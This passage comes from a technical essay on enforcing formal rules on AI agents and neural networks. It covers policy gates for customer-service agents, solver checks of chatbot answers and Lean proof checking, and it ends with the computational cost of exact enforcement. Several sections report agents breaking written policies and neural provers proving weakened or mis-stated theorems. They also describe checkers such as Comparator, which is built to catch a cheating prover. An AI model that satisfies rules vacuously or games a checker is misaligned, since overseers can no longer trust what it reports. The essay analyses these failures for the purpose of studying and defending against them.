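With the final rules, the share of state-changing calls that broke the written policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. In the airline test, violating calls fell from 234 to 3, while compliant calls fell only from 119 to 113. The remaining violations presumably involve clauses that the translation left out or stated too weakly, since the gate always runs its checks. The airline's starting figure of 66.3% depends on how its confirmation clause is interpreted. Under a more permissive reading, the agent without a gate broke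 the policy in 36.8% of state-changing calls.

Translation can also make rules too strict. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used a language model to turn Hong and colleagues' medical-records policy into Cedar, and checked the result with a second model and Cedar's tools. They work for Sondera, which makes software of this kind. On recordings of ordinary tasks, their rules blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues take this as a sign that their rules cover more of the policy than the hand-written ones. But the agent would also almost never be able to update a record, and they did not measure whether it could still do its work. They do report that overly narrow policies in field tests can lead developers to switch the protection off.

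Rules that allow too much are harder to notice than rules that block too much, because people rarely complain about having too much access. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) found that language models can explain an access policy consistently and still fail to rebuild an equivalent one, and warns that small deviations can silently grant too much access.

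### Automated reasoning checks on answers

AWS sells a related service, Automated Reasoning checks, which checks a chatbot's answers to customers against company policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how it works. In advance, a language model translates the policy document into variables and logical rules, which a person can correct. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas about numbers and true-or-false variables can all be true at once, then checks these against the policy. The result is "valid" if the policy and the premises force the conclusion, "invalid" if they rule it out, and "satisfiable" if they leave it open. If the three translations disagree,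 the service reports an ambiguity instead.

A solver can catch errors that language models miss. In An and colleagues' example, a pensioner with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot wrongly answers that this is not enough. The ticket costs $35.75 with the ordinary senior discount, but the park also sells credits at 60 cents per dollar of admission. Using $15 of credits reduces the discount but still brings the total down to $35.34. The solver found this combination, while two language models that An and colleagues asked accepted the chatbot's answer.

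Translation is again the least reliable step. An and colleagues measured its effect by checking 563 statements against policy documents three times each, using uncorrected translations of the policies.

| Version | Wrong statements it approved | Correct statements it approved |
|---|---|---|
| One translation per answer | 4.8% | 28.0% |
| Three translations that must agree | 1.8% | 14.9% |

They report a "soundness" of 99.4% for the stricter version. This is the share of all 1,689 decisions that were not wrong approvals, so a service that never approved anything would score 100%, and An and colleagues say that the measure rewards abstention. Of the 179 approvals, 10 were wrong, or about one in 18. When AWS launched the service, it claimed up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), but in this test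 the service recognised about 15% of the correct responses. A later Amazon post, *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, limits the 99% to unambiguous translations.

Human correction helped in a small case study of an airline's refund policy. The policy first denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and later lists exceptions. The translation into formal rules missed the exceptions, so the rules contradicted each other for a passenger whom the airline had denied boarding. After several hours of correction, the service approved none of the 18 wrong statements, down from 2, and 45.5% of the correct ones, up from 25%. About a third of the test cases were not used in making the corrections.

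Requiring several translations to agree works only if they contain different mistakes. In a test on generated code in *FCP* (2026), independent translators chose the same wrong reading of an ambiguous requirement, and the system issued 3 false certificates alongside 87 true ones. Adding translators that deliberately adopt the alternative readings of ambiguous phrases removed the 3 false certificates but also held back 12 of the true ones.

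### Permitted steps, harmful sequences

Rules on actions are useful because people can check them without understanding the agent. Whether a refund exceeds 100 euros doesn't depend on why the agent proposed it, and the check stays the same when the company replaces the model. Better models alone do not ensure that an agent follows the rules. In Hong and colleagues' airline test, moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut the share of runs with violations from 52% to 20%, which is still too high for a company that cannot tolerate one irreversible mistake.

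A sequence of permitted actions can still cause harm. The example rule allows each of three 60-euro refunds for the same order, which total 180 euros. An agent may be permitted to read a customer's file and to send emails, but not to email the file. Mondl and colleagues note that Cedar keeps no memory of earlier actions, so it can't detect either pattern on its own.

Designers can give a rule a memory of earlier actions. If the surrounding software records earlier refunds on an order, the rule can require approval once the total exceeds 100 euros. Yu and colleagues' gate collects facts from tool results and the user's messages, and *LEANGUARD* checks each call against the history of the run. These records serve the same purpose as the automaton in a computed shield. A narrower objection remains, because a rule with memory covers only the sequences that its designers anticipated. For example,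 a total per order misses refunds spread over several orders, and a total per customer misses refunds spread over several accounts.

The importance of rules about the order of calls or the flow of information depends on the agent. Only 5 of the 93 enforceable requirements in Hong and colleagues' study needed such rules, which favours simple checks for an agent with a fixed job and a dozen tools. The case for simple checks is weaker for agents with open-ended jobs. None of the 55 safety benchmarks for general-purpose agents that Hong and colleagues reviewed stated checkable rules for the agent's behaviour as a whole. When such an agent runs code, a single permitted action can contain a long sequence of steps. Wang and colleagues' rule against untrusted websites, for instance, searches the program's text for an address outside an approved list and for a command that prints or saves data. They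 concede that tracing how data moves through the program would be more accurate.

Hong and colleagues found four kinds of requirements that could not be translated into formal rules: rules about tone, bans on unsupported statements, prescribed conversational procedures, and rules that need common sense. The airline's instruction not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks is of the last kind. They suggest that a company could replace it with a rule that blocks the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can enforce that rule perfectly, but a customer who writes "I want compensation for the delay" would get nothing.

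## How an output can obey a rule and miss its purpose

A rule usually excludes some bad outputs without narrowing the choice to the one its designers want. The outputs it still permits may include an empty answer, an invented value or a command that keeps a robot still.

### Satisfying "if A then B" by avoiding A

An implication is true whenever its condition is false, so a classifier can satisfy "if cat then animal" by never predicting "cat". Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, tested for it with handwritten digits. They removed the label of every 6 from the training data and supplied the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, the original is a 6. A network could satisfy this rule by learning what a 6 looks like, or vacuously, by no longer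 reading upside-down 6s as 9s.

The table gives percentages on new images. The last two columns cover only the sixes, and a six satisfies the rule if it meets the condition in either column. DeepStochLog, like DeepProbLog, combines a neural network with a probabilistic logic program.

| Method | All digits read correctly | Upside-down 6 not read as 9 | 6 read as 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without the rule | 88.4 | 33.0 | 0.0 |
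| DeepProbLog | 87.2 | 93.7 | 0.0 |
| Logic tensor network | 60.5 | 99.6 | 7.8 |
| Semantic loss | 76.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0 | 35.0 | 97.7 |
| Takemura and Inoue's matrix method | 96.7 | 77.7 | 92.3 |

With semantic loss, the network obeyed the rule on every 6 but recognised none of them. Its accuracy over all digits also fell by 12 points.

The gradients of semantic loss may explain why. Let a be the probability that the upside-down image is a 9, and b the probability that the original is a 6. The rule's probability is 1 − a(1 − b). No labelled image ever shows a 6, so early in training b is tiny, say 0.01, while a might be 0.9. Raising b or lowering a by the same small amount would increase the rule's probability about equally. But training adjusts the raw scores, and a softmax probability near zero barely responds to its score. The gradient is therefore ten times as large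 for the "9" score as for the "6" score. If b is still 0.01 when a has fallen to 0.1, the gradient is ninety times as large, and the loss does almost nothing to teach the network to recognise a 6.

DeepStochLog and the matrix method did learn to recognise sixes. Takemura and Inoue attribute their matrix method's success to its direct link between each network output and one logical statement, but they concede that this can't be the whole explanation, since NeurASP has the same link and recognised no sixes. The matrix method's results also varied. It recognised 42% of sixes on USPS, a second collection of digits. When 9 was the missing digit, it recognised 66% of nines on the original collection and 19% on USPS.

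### Required fields with nothing to put in them

Suppose a JSON schema requires a due date, and a model reads an invoice without one. Without a mask, the model would write "null", JSON's symbol for a missing value, 97% of the time and invent a date 3% of the time. If the schema accepts only dates, the mask blocks "null", and every output contains an invented date. Each output passes validation, and nothing in it distinguishes the invented date from a real one.

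Tests of structured output can count a text as a success even if it contains an invented value. Geng and colleagues' coverage figures, for instance, do not measure how often models invent values. Designers can allow "null" in the schema for missing values, but the model may then also return null for dates that an invoice does contain.

### Agents that stay put

Inaction satisfies any prohibition, and a strict shield can force inaction. Suppose that on the icy grid the top middle cell is icy too, and the safety model lists it correctly. A strict shield then closes both routes to the goal, and the robot can only move up and down the left column. It never enters the pit, and the shield's theorem still holds, but the robot never reaches the goal. Something close to this happened in Heck and colleagues' slippery corridor.

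Even without a shield, a robot can learn to stay still. Suppose each attempt has a 95% chance of reaching the goal, for a reward of 1, and a 5% chance of a fall, for a penalty of c. An attempt then earns 0.95 − 0.05c on average. Once c exceeds 19, standing still, which earns 0, is the better policy. A designer who keeps raising the penalty to make the robot safer eventually gets one that never falls because it never attempts the task.

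The rule "reach the goal within 30 steps" forbids the agent from doing nothing. But on the grid with two icy cells, no strategy can guarantee that the agent follows both this rule and "never enter the pit", so a shield that strictly enforced both would have no action to allow. However the rules are worded, the designer has to accept some risk or give up the goal.

### How a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof

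Mathematicians can write definitions, statements and proofs in Lean, a programming language whose kernel, a small program, checks that every step of a proof follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and a few axioms. Neural provers, usually language models with access to Lean, now write such proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe a procedure that treats the prover as a possible cheat:

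1. People fix the formal statement in advance and leave a placeholder, `sorry`, where the proof should go.
2. The prover writes a candidate proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again until it succeeds or its budget runs out.
3. A program called Comparator compiles the trusted statement and the submission separately, each in an isolated environment.
4. Comparator rejects the submission unless its theorem, and every definition the theorem depends on, match the trusted copy exactly.
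5. It rejects any proof that uses axioms beyond Lean's standard three. Lean treats a leftover `sorry` as an extra axiom, so an unfinished proof fails here.
6. It replays the whole proof through the kernel from the beginning.

Small changes to these conditions affect what counts as a proof. *h1* (2026) reports that banning one command, `native_decide`, removed 35 previously accepted proofs across nine runs. The command accepts the output of a compiled program as proof, so it relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. The 35 proofs may be correct, but they rested on a weaker guarantee.

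Proof checking is the strongest filter in this comparison because it guarantees the most from the fewest assumptions. A Lean proof needs neither a safety model nor trusted records, and it can cover infinitely many cases, such as every whole number. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, a user still has to trust only the kernel, Comparator and its isolated environment. Lean's developers have had to fix at least one exploitable bug, so even this trust is not absolute. The network that writes the proof does not need to be reliable, because the kernel rejects failed proofs.

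The kernel can also catch errors that specialists miss. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof that ChatGPT drafted. The proof needed a function that never sends two inputs to the same output, but the function in the draft lacked this property. Aristotle, a prover from Harmonic, completed a Lean proof with a modified function that had it. The mathematicians noticed the gap only afterwards, and had to translate the Lean proof into ordinary language to learn how Aristotle had closed it.

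### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

The kernel checks the proof against the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement expresses the intended problem. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) documents many mismatches in a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements that Google DeepMind maintains. One definition was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 1 + x, but it required an odd coefficient for every power of x, including powers that do not occur in the polynomial. Those powers have coefficient 0, which is even, so no polynomial fits the definition, and any theorem about "every polynomial with odd coefficients" would be vacuously true.

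Many of the best-documented cases come from the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Given constants ε and C, Problem 728 asks for whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b both larger than εn, such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. (The factorial n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n.) The original text also required a + b to exceed n by more than C log n. But if b = n, the two products are identical. For example, a = 50 and b = n = 100 are a trivial solution that meets every condition when ε and C are both 0.1.

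The repaired version also requires a + b to exceed n by less than C′ log n. With C′ = 0.2 and b = n = 100, a would have to be both above 10 and below 0.93, which is impossible, and the same trick fails for every other n. The flaw in the Lean statement came from its source. When Kevin Barreto announced a proof by Aristotle in January 2026, the website's statement of the problem was still vague, and according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) it wasn't clear whether he had settled the intended version. The problem now counts as solved.

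Aristotle had also proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean in November 2025. In a discussion of the result, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct. He added that Erdős had posed two versions of the problem, and that the proof settled the easier one and appeared to contribute nothing to the harder one. The mathematical physicist John Baez reports that Aristotle found a trivial proof of problem 480 that relied on an error in the formal statement.

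Some statements also contain a required field, such as a number that the prover must fill in and then prove correct. If the question is "what is 1/2 × 2?", the answer 0 can pass, because division of whole numbers in Lean rounds down, so 1/2 is 0. The collection therefore fixes the type of number in advance. A prover can still restate the question as its answer. Asked "what is the smallest n with property P?", it can answer "the smallest n with property P". Lean can verify this answer because its check doesn't test whether an answer is informative.

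Contributors to the collection had fixed 291 mis-stated problems by the time of the paper. About 87% of the errors arose in translating a clear informal problem. Most were wrong quantifiers, missing conditions, or oversights about how Lean treats numbers and other objects. In 8% of cases, the source relied on conventions that specialists take for granted, and in the remaining 5% the source was wrong.

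A misstated problem does not always lead to a bad proof being accepted. An audit of 100 statements found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Of these, seven were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. The sample excluded open problems, whose statements may be harder to check because nobody has a proof to compare them with.

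Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, show how large the problem can be without advance checks of the statements. They gave 700 Erdős problems marked "open" to Aletheia, an AI system that writes proofs in ordinary language. Experts could grade 200 of the answers that passed an automatic screen:

| Grade | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
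| Correct, but for a reading that missed the intended problem | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

Most of the 50 misses came from website conventions that nobody had given Aletheia. Eight of the 13 successes were on problems that already had solutions in the literature.

A complete Lean proof would close only part of the gap that these figures reveal, though *LeanMarathon* (2026) says it closes the gap. It would rule out the 137 flawed answers, since nobody can complete a Lean proof from a faulty argument without repairing it, but not the 50 that misread the problem, because the kernel would accept a correct proof of the wrong reading. Feng, Trinh and colleagues state that formal verification cannot help with misinterpreted problems.

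### OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI says it will add more Lean versions and that results without one could contain errors.

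The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The revisions concerned proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A Lean proof would expose a sign error in the argument it covers, but not a hypothesis that is stronger than readers expect or a result that someone else had already published.

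How much a Lean proof adds depends partly on who wrote the formal statement and when. For an earlier release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help and the model then formalised each argument. If the model writes both the formal statement and the proof, an independent reader has to compare the statement with the manuscript.

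OpenAI used a safer procedure for its September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It took the Lean statement from the *Formal Conjectures* collection, where contributors had written it beforehand, and changed only technical details and notation. The proof covers fluids under an external force and establishes two of the four alternatives in the official prize problem. A statement written in advance can still be wrong, but nobody can have adjusted it to suit the proof.

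### Does optimisation make misses more likely?

A rule gives a network no reason to prefer one permitted output over another. The choice depends on other influences, such as the network's initialization, the ordinary loss and the steepness of the gradient toward each output. A network can often satisfy a rule most easily by avoiding predictions that the rule applies to, so enforcing the same rule more strongly will probably produce more outputs that obey it but miss its purpose.

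Experiments support this, with exceptions. In the test with the missing 6, five of the seven methods that used the rule ended up recognising fewer than 8% of sixes. The same drift appeared in Ahmed and colleagues' Super Mario levels, which had no pipes, and in De Santis and colleagues' experiment, where accuracy collapsed when they trained on all their rules at once. But DeepStochLog and the matrix method learned the 6 from the same rule, and a weaker penalty applied later in training kept most of the pipes. Training on a rule therefore often causes this drift, but the method and the timing can prevent it.

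A neural prover can produce the same kind of miss through search alone, because mis-stated problems are often easier than the intended ones. Suppose three of 100 statements are weaker than intended, as in the audit. On 68 difficult Erdős problems that Bloom selected, the best of five AI systems, GPT-6 Astra, solved 3%, and the others solved none. A prover that solves all three weak statements and 3% of the other 97 produces about six proofs, half of them for the wrong problem. If it solved 60% of the other 97, it would produce about 61 proofs, and the three wrong ones would make up only 5%. This is only an illustration, because the rates come from different collections. It suggests that misses dominate when the intended problems are much harder than the mis-stated ones, and that a more capable prover would reduce their share but not their number.

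*Formal Conjectures* reports that when people inspect the proofs and disproofs produced by automated provers across the collection, they mainly find mis-stated problems. An earlier agent resolved nine of 353 formal Erdős statements. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, these nine statements covered seven problems, and the agent unambiguously resolved four of them. One of the others, problem 741, depended on the meaning of "density". The agent disproved it under one reading and proved it under another, and a third reading remains open.

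Designers of these systems expect such behaviour. *AIProver* (2026), which translates mathematics into Lean, instructs its agent not to weaken a statement or add hypotheses that make it trivial, but this is only a soft constraint. Comparator imposes a hard constraint by requiring the submitted theorem to match the trusted copy, which helps only if the trusted copy is correct.

### Repairing the rule

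Defenders of formal rules can reply that every miss shows how to write a better rule. Takemura and Inoue tested this with a reasoning shortcut, in which a network gets the sums right but misreads the digits. They trained networks on images of the digits 0 to 4 in only four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Three readings of the digits 2, 3 and 4 fit these sums. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the correct reading, and also adding 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4 makes that reading easier to learn.

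| Digits read correctly (%) | Four sums | Five sums | Seven sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP | 41.1 | 97.4 | 99.3 |
| Matrix method | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |
| Semantic loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 27.1 |
| Logic tensor network | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |

The better rules nearly solved the problem for NeurASP and the matrix method, but the logic tensor network's score stayed at 19.1%, roughly what a network would get by reading every image as the same digit. As on MNIST-EvenOdd, ruling out the wrong solutions did not ensure that training found the right one.

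In mathematics, correcting flawed formal statements has become routine. Provers regularly attempt the whole *Formal Conjectures* collection, and people examine any result for an open conjecture and correct the statement if the proof settles a different problem. More than a third of the collection consists of simple tests and basic facts about definitions, which can expose an error before anyone attempts the hard problem. Some corrections also reach the original sources. Erdős problem 978 gained several explicit conditions after repeated attempts to formalise it, and *h1* proved two conjectures only after correcting their statements.

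This process can end when the requirement has a precise meaning that people already agree on and that depends on few definitions. *OEIS Open* (2026) argues this for conjectures about integer sequences, which mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations, so there is less to misstate. The process is much harder to finish when the intention is unclear. Erdős problem 75 was an accurate copy of Erdős's text, and Aletheia solved it correctly, but outside experts then explained that Erdős's formulation was flawed, an error nobody could have found by comparing the formula with its source.

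Mathematicians can also repair a flawed specification more easily than the designers of an agent that issues refunds. Few proofs of open problems are accepted, so a specialist can study each one for weeks, and a proof of the wrong statement harms nobody in the meantime. A refund agent may act thousands of times a day. Its designers may learn of a loophole only after the company has lost money through it, and each new product or policy change can open another.

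## The computing cost of exact enforcement

The amount of computation needed to enforce a correct rule depends on what the program must determine. A validator only checks whether one finished text obeys a schema, which is easy at any size. A semantic probabilistic layer needs the total probability of all valid outputs, and computing it can become unmanageable with a few dozen items.

### From checking to counting

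Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, use a small example with three outputs, a, b and c, whose probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.25. The rule is "a or b, and if b then c". A program can face four problems about it, in order of difficulty:

1. Does a given output obey the rule? The program puts the values into the formula, which takes time proportional to the formula's length. This problem is in the class P, the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.
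2. Is there any valid output? This is the satisfiability problem. It is in the class NP, the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. It is also NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. In the example, "a alone" is valid. With 100 outputs there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and every known method takes exponential time on some formulas.
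3. Which valid output is the most probable? This is at least as hard, because the answer is itself a valid output. Here it is again "a alone", with a probability of 0.3375.
4. How probable are the valid outputs together? Four of the eight combinations are valid, and their probabilities add up to 0.475. This is a counting problem. The class #P contains the problems that ask how many solutions an NP problem has, and a #P-hard problem is at least as hard as all of them.

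The fourth problem involves counting. If a network gives each of its n outputs a probability of 0.5, all 2ⁿ combinations are equally likely, so multiplying the total probability of the valid combinations by 2ⁿ gives the number of them. The entropy penalty from the path experiments has the same difficulty. Ahmed and colleagues point out that if all valid outputs are equally probable, their entropy is the logarithm of their number.

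### The ranking rule

Counting can be hard even when finding a valid output is trivial. In the sushi task, a network that ranks n kinds of sushi has n² outputs, where pᵢⱼ is the probability it gives to kind i taking position j. Any ordering is valid, so a program can produce one immediately.

The probability of one particular ordering is the product of pᵢⱼ over the n outputs it makes true and of 1 − pᵢⱼ over the rest. This equals the product of 1 − pᵢⱼ over all n² outputs, times the product of the odds rᵢⱼ = pᵢⱼ/(1 − pᵢⱼ) over the n true ones. The first factor is the same for every ordering. Adding up all the orderings therefore gives

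P(valid) = ∏ (1 − pᵢⱼ) × perm(R),

where R is the matrix of odds. Its permanent, perm(R), is the sum, over all ways of picking one entry from each row and each column, of the product of the picked entries. Here is a case with two kinds of sushi:

| | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| Tuna | 0.8 (odds 4) | 0.5 (odds 1) |
| Eel | 0.5 (odds 1) | 0.75 (odds 3) |

The permanent is 4 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 13, and the product of the four values of 1 − p is 0.0125, so the outputs form a valid ranking with probability 13 × 0.0125 = 0.1625.

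The determinant of the same matrix is 4 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 11. The determinant and the permanent differ only in the signs of their terms, but a computer can find the determinant in roughly n^2.4 steps, while Valiant (1979), in *The Complexity of Computing the Permanent*, proved that the permanent is #P-complete even for matrices of 0s and 1s. His result also applies to the network. For any such matrix, setting p to 0.5 where the entry is 1 and to 0 where it is 0 makes the odds equal to the entries, so a fast program for the probability of a valid ranking would also compute the matrix's permanent.

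Four items have 24 possible orderings, and 20 items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The best general method, Ryser's, goes through sets of positions instead of listing the orderings. In the example, using both positions gives the product of the row sums, (4 + 1) × (1 + 3) = 20. This total wrongly includes the cases where both kinds take the same position, which contribute 4 × 1 = 4 for first place and 1 × 3 = 3 for second, so subtracting them gives the correct total of 13. For n items, the method takes about n × 2ⁿ steps, or 21 million for 20 items, which a computer can handle.

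However, each further item doubles the work. *On Symbolic Approaches for Computing the Matrix Permanent* (Chakraborty, Shrotri and Vardi, 2019) reports that Ryser's method consistently exceeded a limit of 1,800 seconds from 35 items on. General-purpose counting programs could not handle matrices even half as large in the same time. A computer a thousand times faster would add only about ten items. According to *Exponential Time Complexity of the Permanent and the Tutte Polynomial* (2012), no method can avoid exponential growth under a standard hypothesis about how hard satisfiability is.

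Compiling the rule in advance does not help either. De Colnet (2021), in *A Lower Bound on DNNF Encodings of Pseudo-Boolean Constraints*, proves that every decomposable circuit for the ranking rule grows exponentially with n. For 100 items, his lower bound is roughly 10¹⁹ gates.

*A Polynomial-Time Approximation Algorithm for the Permanent of a Matrix* (Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda) describes a method for estimating the permanent of any matrix without negative entries, which includes every matrix of odds. With high probability, the estimate is within any chosen percentage of the true value. The running time is polynomial but grows with a high power of n, so the exact method is probably faster for 20 items.

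The circuit for the rule "exactly one" needs only a few operations per output, so 400 outputs take under 2,000 operations, compared with 21 million for the 400 outputs of a 20-item ranking. The ranking rule consists of 2n copies of "exactly one", one for each item and one for each position. The item copies cover separate outputs, so their probabilities multiply, giving 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the sushi example. Adding the position copies lowers the probability to 0.1625 and makes the problem hard, because every output then belongs to two rules.

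| Problem | Rules in general | Ranking | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check an output | easy | easy | easy |
| Find a valid output | NP-hard | easy | easy |
| Find the most probable valid output | NP-hard | polynomial | easy |
| Total probability of valid outputs | #P-hard | #P-hard | linear |

The third row assumes independent outputs. For rankings, the problem is to choose matrix entries, one from each row and column, with the largest product, and *Tropical Circuits with Scalar Multiplication Gates* (2026) notes that such optimisation takes polynomial time. A system can therefore always return the best valid ranking of 100 items, but it cannot compute exactly how probable that ranking is among the valid ones.

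### Learning from a rule

Training with semantic loss requires the slope of the rule's probability with respect to each output. Maene and colleagues show that this slope is the rule's probability with the output fixed to true minus its probability with the output fixed to false. In their example, the rule holds with probability 0.925 if output a is true and 0.025 if it is false, so the slope is 0.9. Exact slopes are therefore as hard to compute as the probability itself.

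Training can often use approximate gradients, but approximating them reliably is also NP-hard. Maene and colleagues call an approximation reliable if it is within a set percentage of the true gradient with high probability. They use relative error because gradients early in training can be so small that an estimate of zero would have a tiny squared error, yet the network would learn nothing from it.

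The simplest estimate draws random outputs from the network's probabilities and records which ones obey the rule. On the four-by-four grid, a network that gives every segment a probability of 0.5 would draw a valid path between opposite corners about once in 91,000 attempts. Valid samples become more common as the network becomes more confident. In a task where networks learned to add four-digit numbers, gradients estimated by sampling were useless for about 700 training steps and then became accurate. Maene and colleagues prove that approximation becomes tractable once a single solution has most of the probability. But in the worst case nearly every output must already favour the right value, so a network may have to learn most of a large task before sampling can help.

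Their own estimator, WeightME, samples only valid outputs. If a variable x is true with probability w, each valid sample contributes 1/w when x is true and −1/(1 − w) when it is false. In the example, a is true in 97.4% of valid samples, so the average is 0.974/0.5 − 0.026/0.5 = 1.89, which is the slope of the rule's log-probability with respect to a's probability. The number of samples needed does not grow with the size of the formula. Drawing valid samples is itself NP-hard, so WeightME uses a satisfiability solver for this step.

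The comparison of estimated and exact gradients used 274 formulas from a yearly model counting competition and 100 tests with the traffic rules of ROAD-R. The scores are cosine similarities, where 1 means the estimate points in the same direction as the exact gradient and 0 means it is perpendicular to it.

| Method | Competition formulas | Traffic rules |
|---|---|---|
| WeightME, 100 valid samples | 0.72–0.82 | 0.96 |
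| Product fuzzy logic | 0.54–0.64 | 0.92 |
| Gödel fuzzy logic | 0.09–0.11 | 0.19 |
| Solutions with the most probability, up to 100 | timed out | 0.69 |
| 10,000 random outputs | 0.00–0.04 | 0.01 |

On the traffic rules, product fuzzy logic performed nearly as well as WeightME with a tiny fraction of the compute. The methods that need little compute had more trouble on the competition formulas. In a second test, on 33 of the easier formulas, none of them could consistently raise the rule's probability within 10,000 steps, although exact solvers handled the same formulas easily. Maene and colleagues had chosen only formulas that exact solvers could finish, which favours exact methods. Still, there is little reason to approximate a rule that compiles.

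### Rules about a whole text

Counting is hard with language models even when the rule is simple. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) considers the rule that a text must have exactly L tokens, the last of which is the end-of-text marker. A finite-state machine with a counter can check this rule.

The proof uses an artificial model that writes m random bits, which assign true or false to the m variables of a formula. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the model stops. Otherwise it writes one more random bit and then stops. With the earlier rule about a, b and c, four of the eight bit strings lead to an immediate stop, so the probability of a four-token text (three bits and the stop token) is 4/8. In general, the probability that the text has length m + 1 is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ᵐ. Computing it is therefore #P-hard,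 though every next-token probability is easy to compute. Finding the model's most probable text is NP-hard because each text that stops early is twice as probable as each of the others.

*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) uses the example of a text that ends in "love". For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, computing the exact probability of such an ending requires summing over about 10⁹⁷ possible beginnings. If the tokens were independent, the answer would be the probability of "love" at the last position.

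Training a model to satisfy a constraint without a filter does not always avoid this computation. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) considers a model that writes a logic problem followed by a proposed solution, and a filter that removes wrong solutions. If an efficient model could produce all and only the texts that pass the filter, it would give a problem a positive probability exactly when the problem had a solution. Computing that probability would then decide satisfiability in polynomial time. Unless P equals NP, such a model cannot exist in every case, so some filters have to stay in place after training.

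These are worst-case results about models built to hide a formula, and ordinary language models may be easier. Pachet and Roy connect the results to familiar failures, such as a line of verse that is one syllable too long or too short, but the connection seems weak. A mask with a syllable counter can force a line of exactly twelve syllables without computing any of these sums, as long as some token always fits. The hard part is producing such lines with the probabilities the model would give them.

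Masking takes little compute only when it is easy to decide whether a partial output has a valid ending. This is easy for a context-free grammar because the answer doesn't depend on the language model. If the rule requires the output to solve a logic problem, computing the mask means solving a satisfiability problem at each step.

### Computing a controller from a temporal rule

Building a shield for a strict safety rule involves no probabilities. It requires solving a game between the agent and its environment, which takes time roughly proportional to the size of the game, but the game can be enormous. Ten robots on a nine-cell grid have 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, joint positions, and a 30-step deadline multiplies that number further because the automaton needs separate states to track how many steps have passed.

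The automaton can also be far larger than the formula it is built from. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that computing a controller from a formula in linear temporal logic takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. The number of steps grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the formula. That is about 4.3 billion for n = 5 and 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for n = 6. This problem is proven to have no fast method in the worst case, whereas nobody has proved the same for NP-hard and #P-hard problems in general.

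Designers can shrink the game by merging states of the safety model. The guarantee still holds if the merged model allows everything that the detailed one does, but the shield then treats more actions as dangerous and blocks them. Designers can also compute safety only for the current situation, as Yüksel and colleagues' drone does when it compares its flying time with its deadline. This works because a simple formula gives the worst case.

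### What each way round gives up

Some methods keep the hard guarantee and lose accuracy in the probabilities, while others lose the guarantee itself.

| Way round | Does every output obey the rule? | Are the probabilities right? |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted rule language | yes | depends on the model |
| Compilation in advance | yes | yes |
| Generating and checking | yes, if the system may return nothing | yes |
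| Mask with an estimated correction | yes, if the text is finished | approximately |
| Sampled slopes in training | only with a hard output step | approximately |
| Fuzzy relaxation | no | no |

**Restricted languages.** Hierarchies, "exactly one" and finite-state rules all allow fast exact methods, provided the model is also simple enough. Pachet and Roy place the boundary at bounded memory. If a fixed number of states summarises the past of both the rule and the model, a program can go through the combinations of states step by step. A simpler model that imitates the language model, as in Ctrl-G, can have such a memory. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes using a hidden Markov model, which gives exact probabilities for any finite-state rule. These probabilities are only approximate for the original model, but every output still satisfies the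 rule if a mask enforces it.

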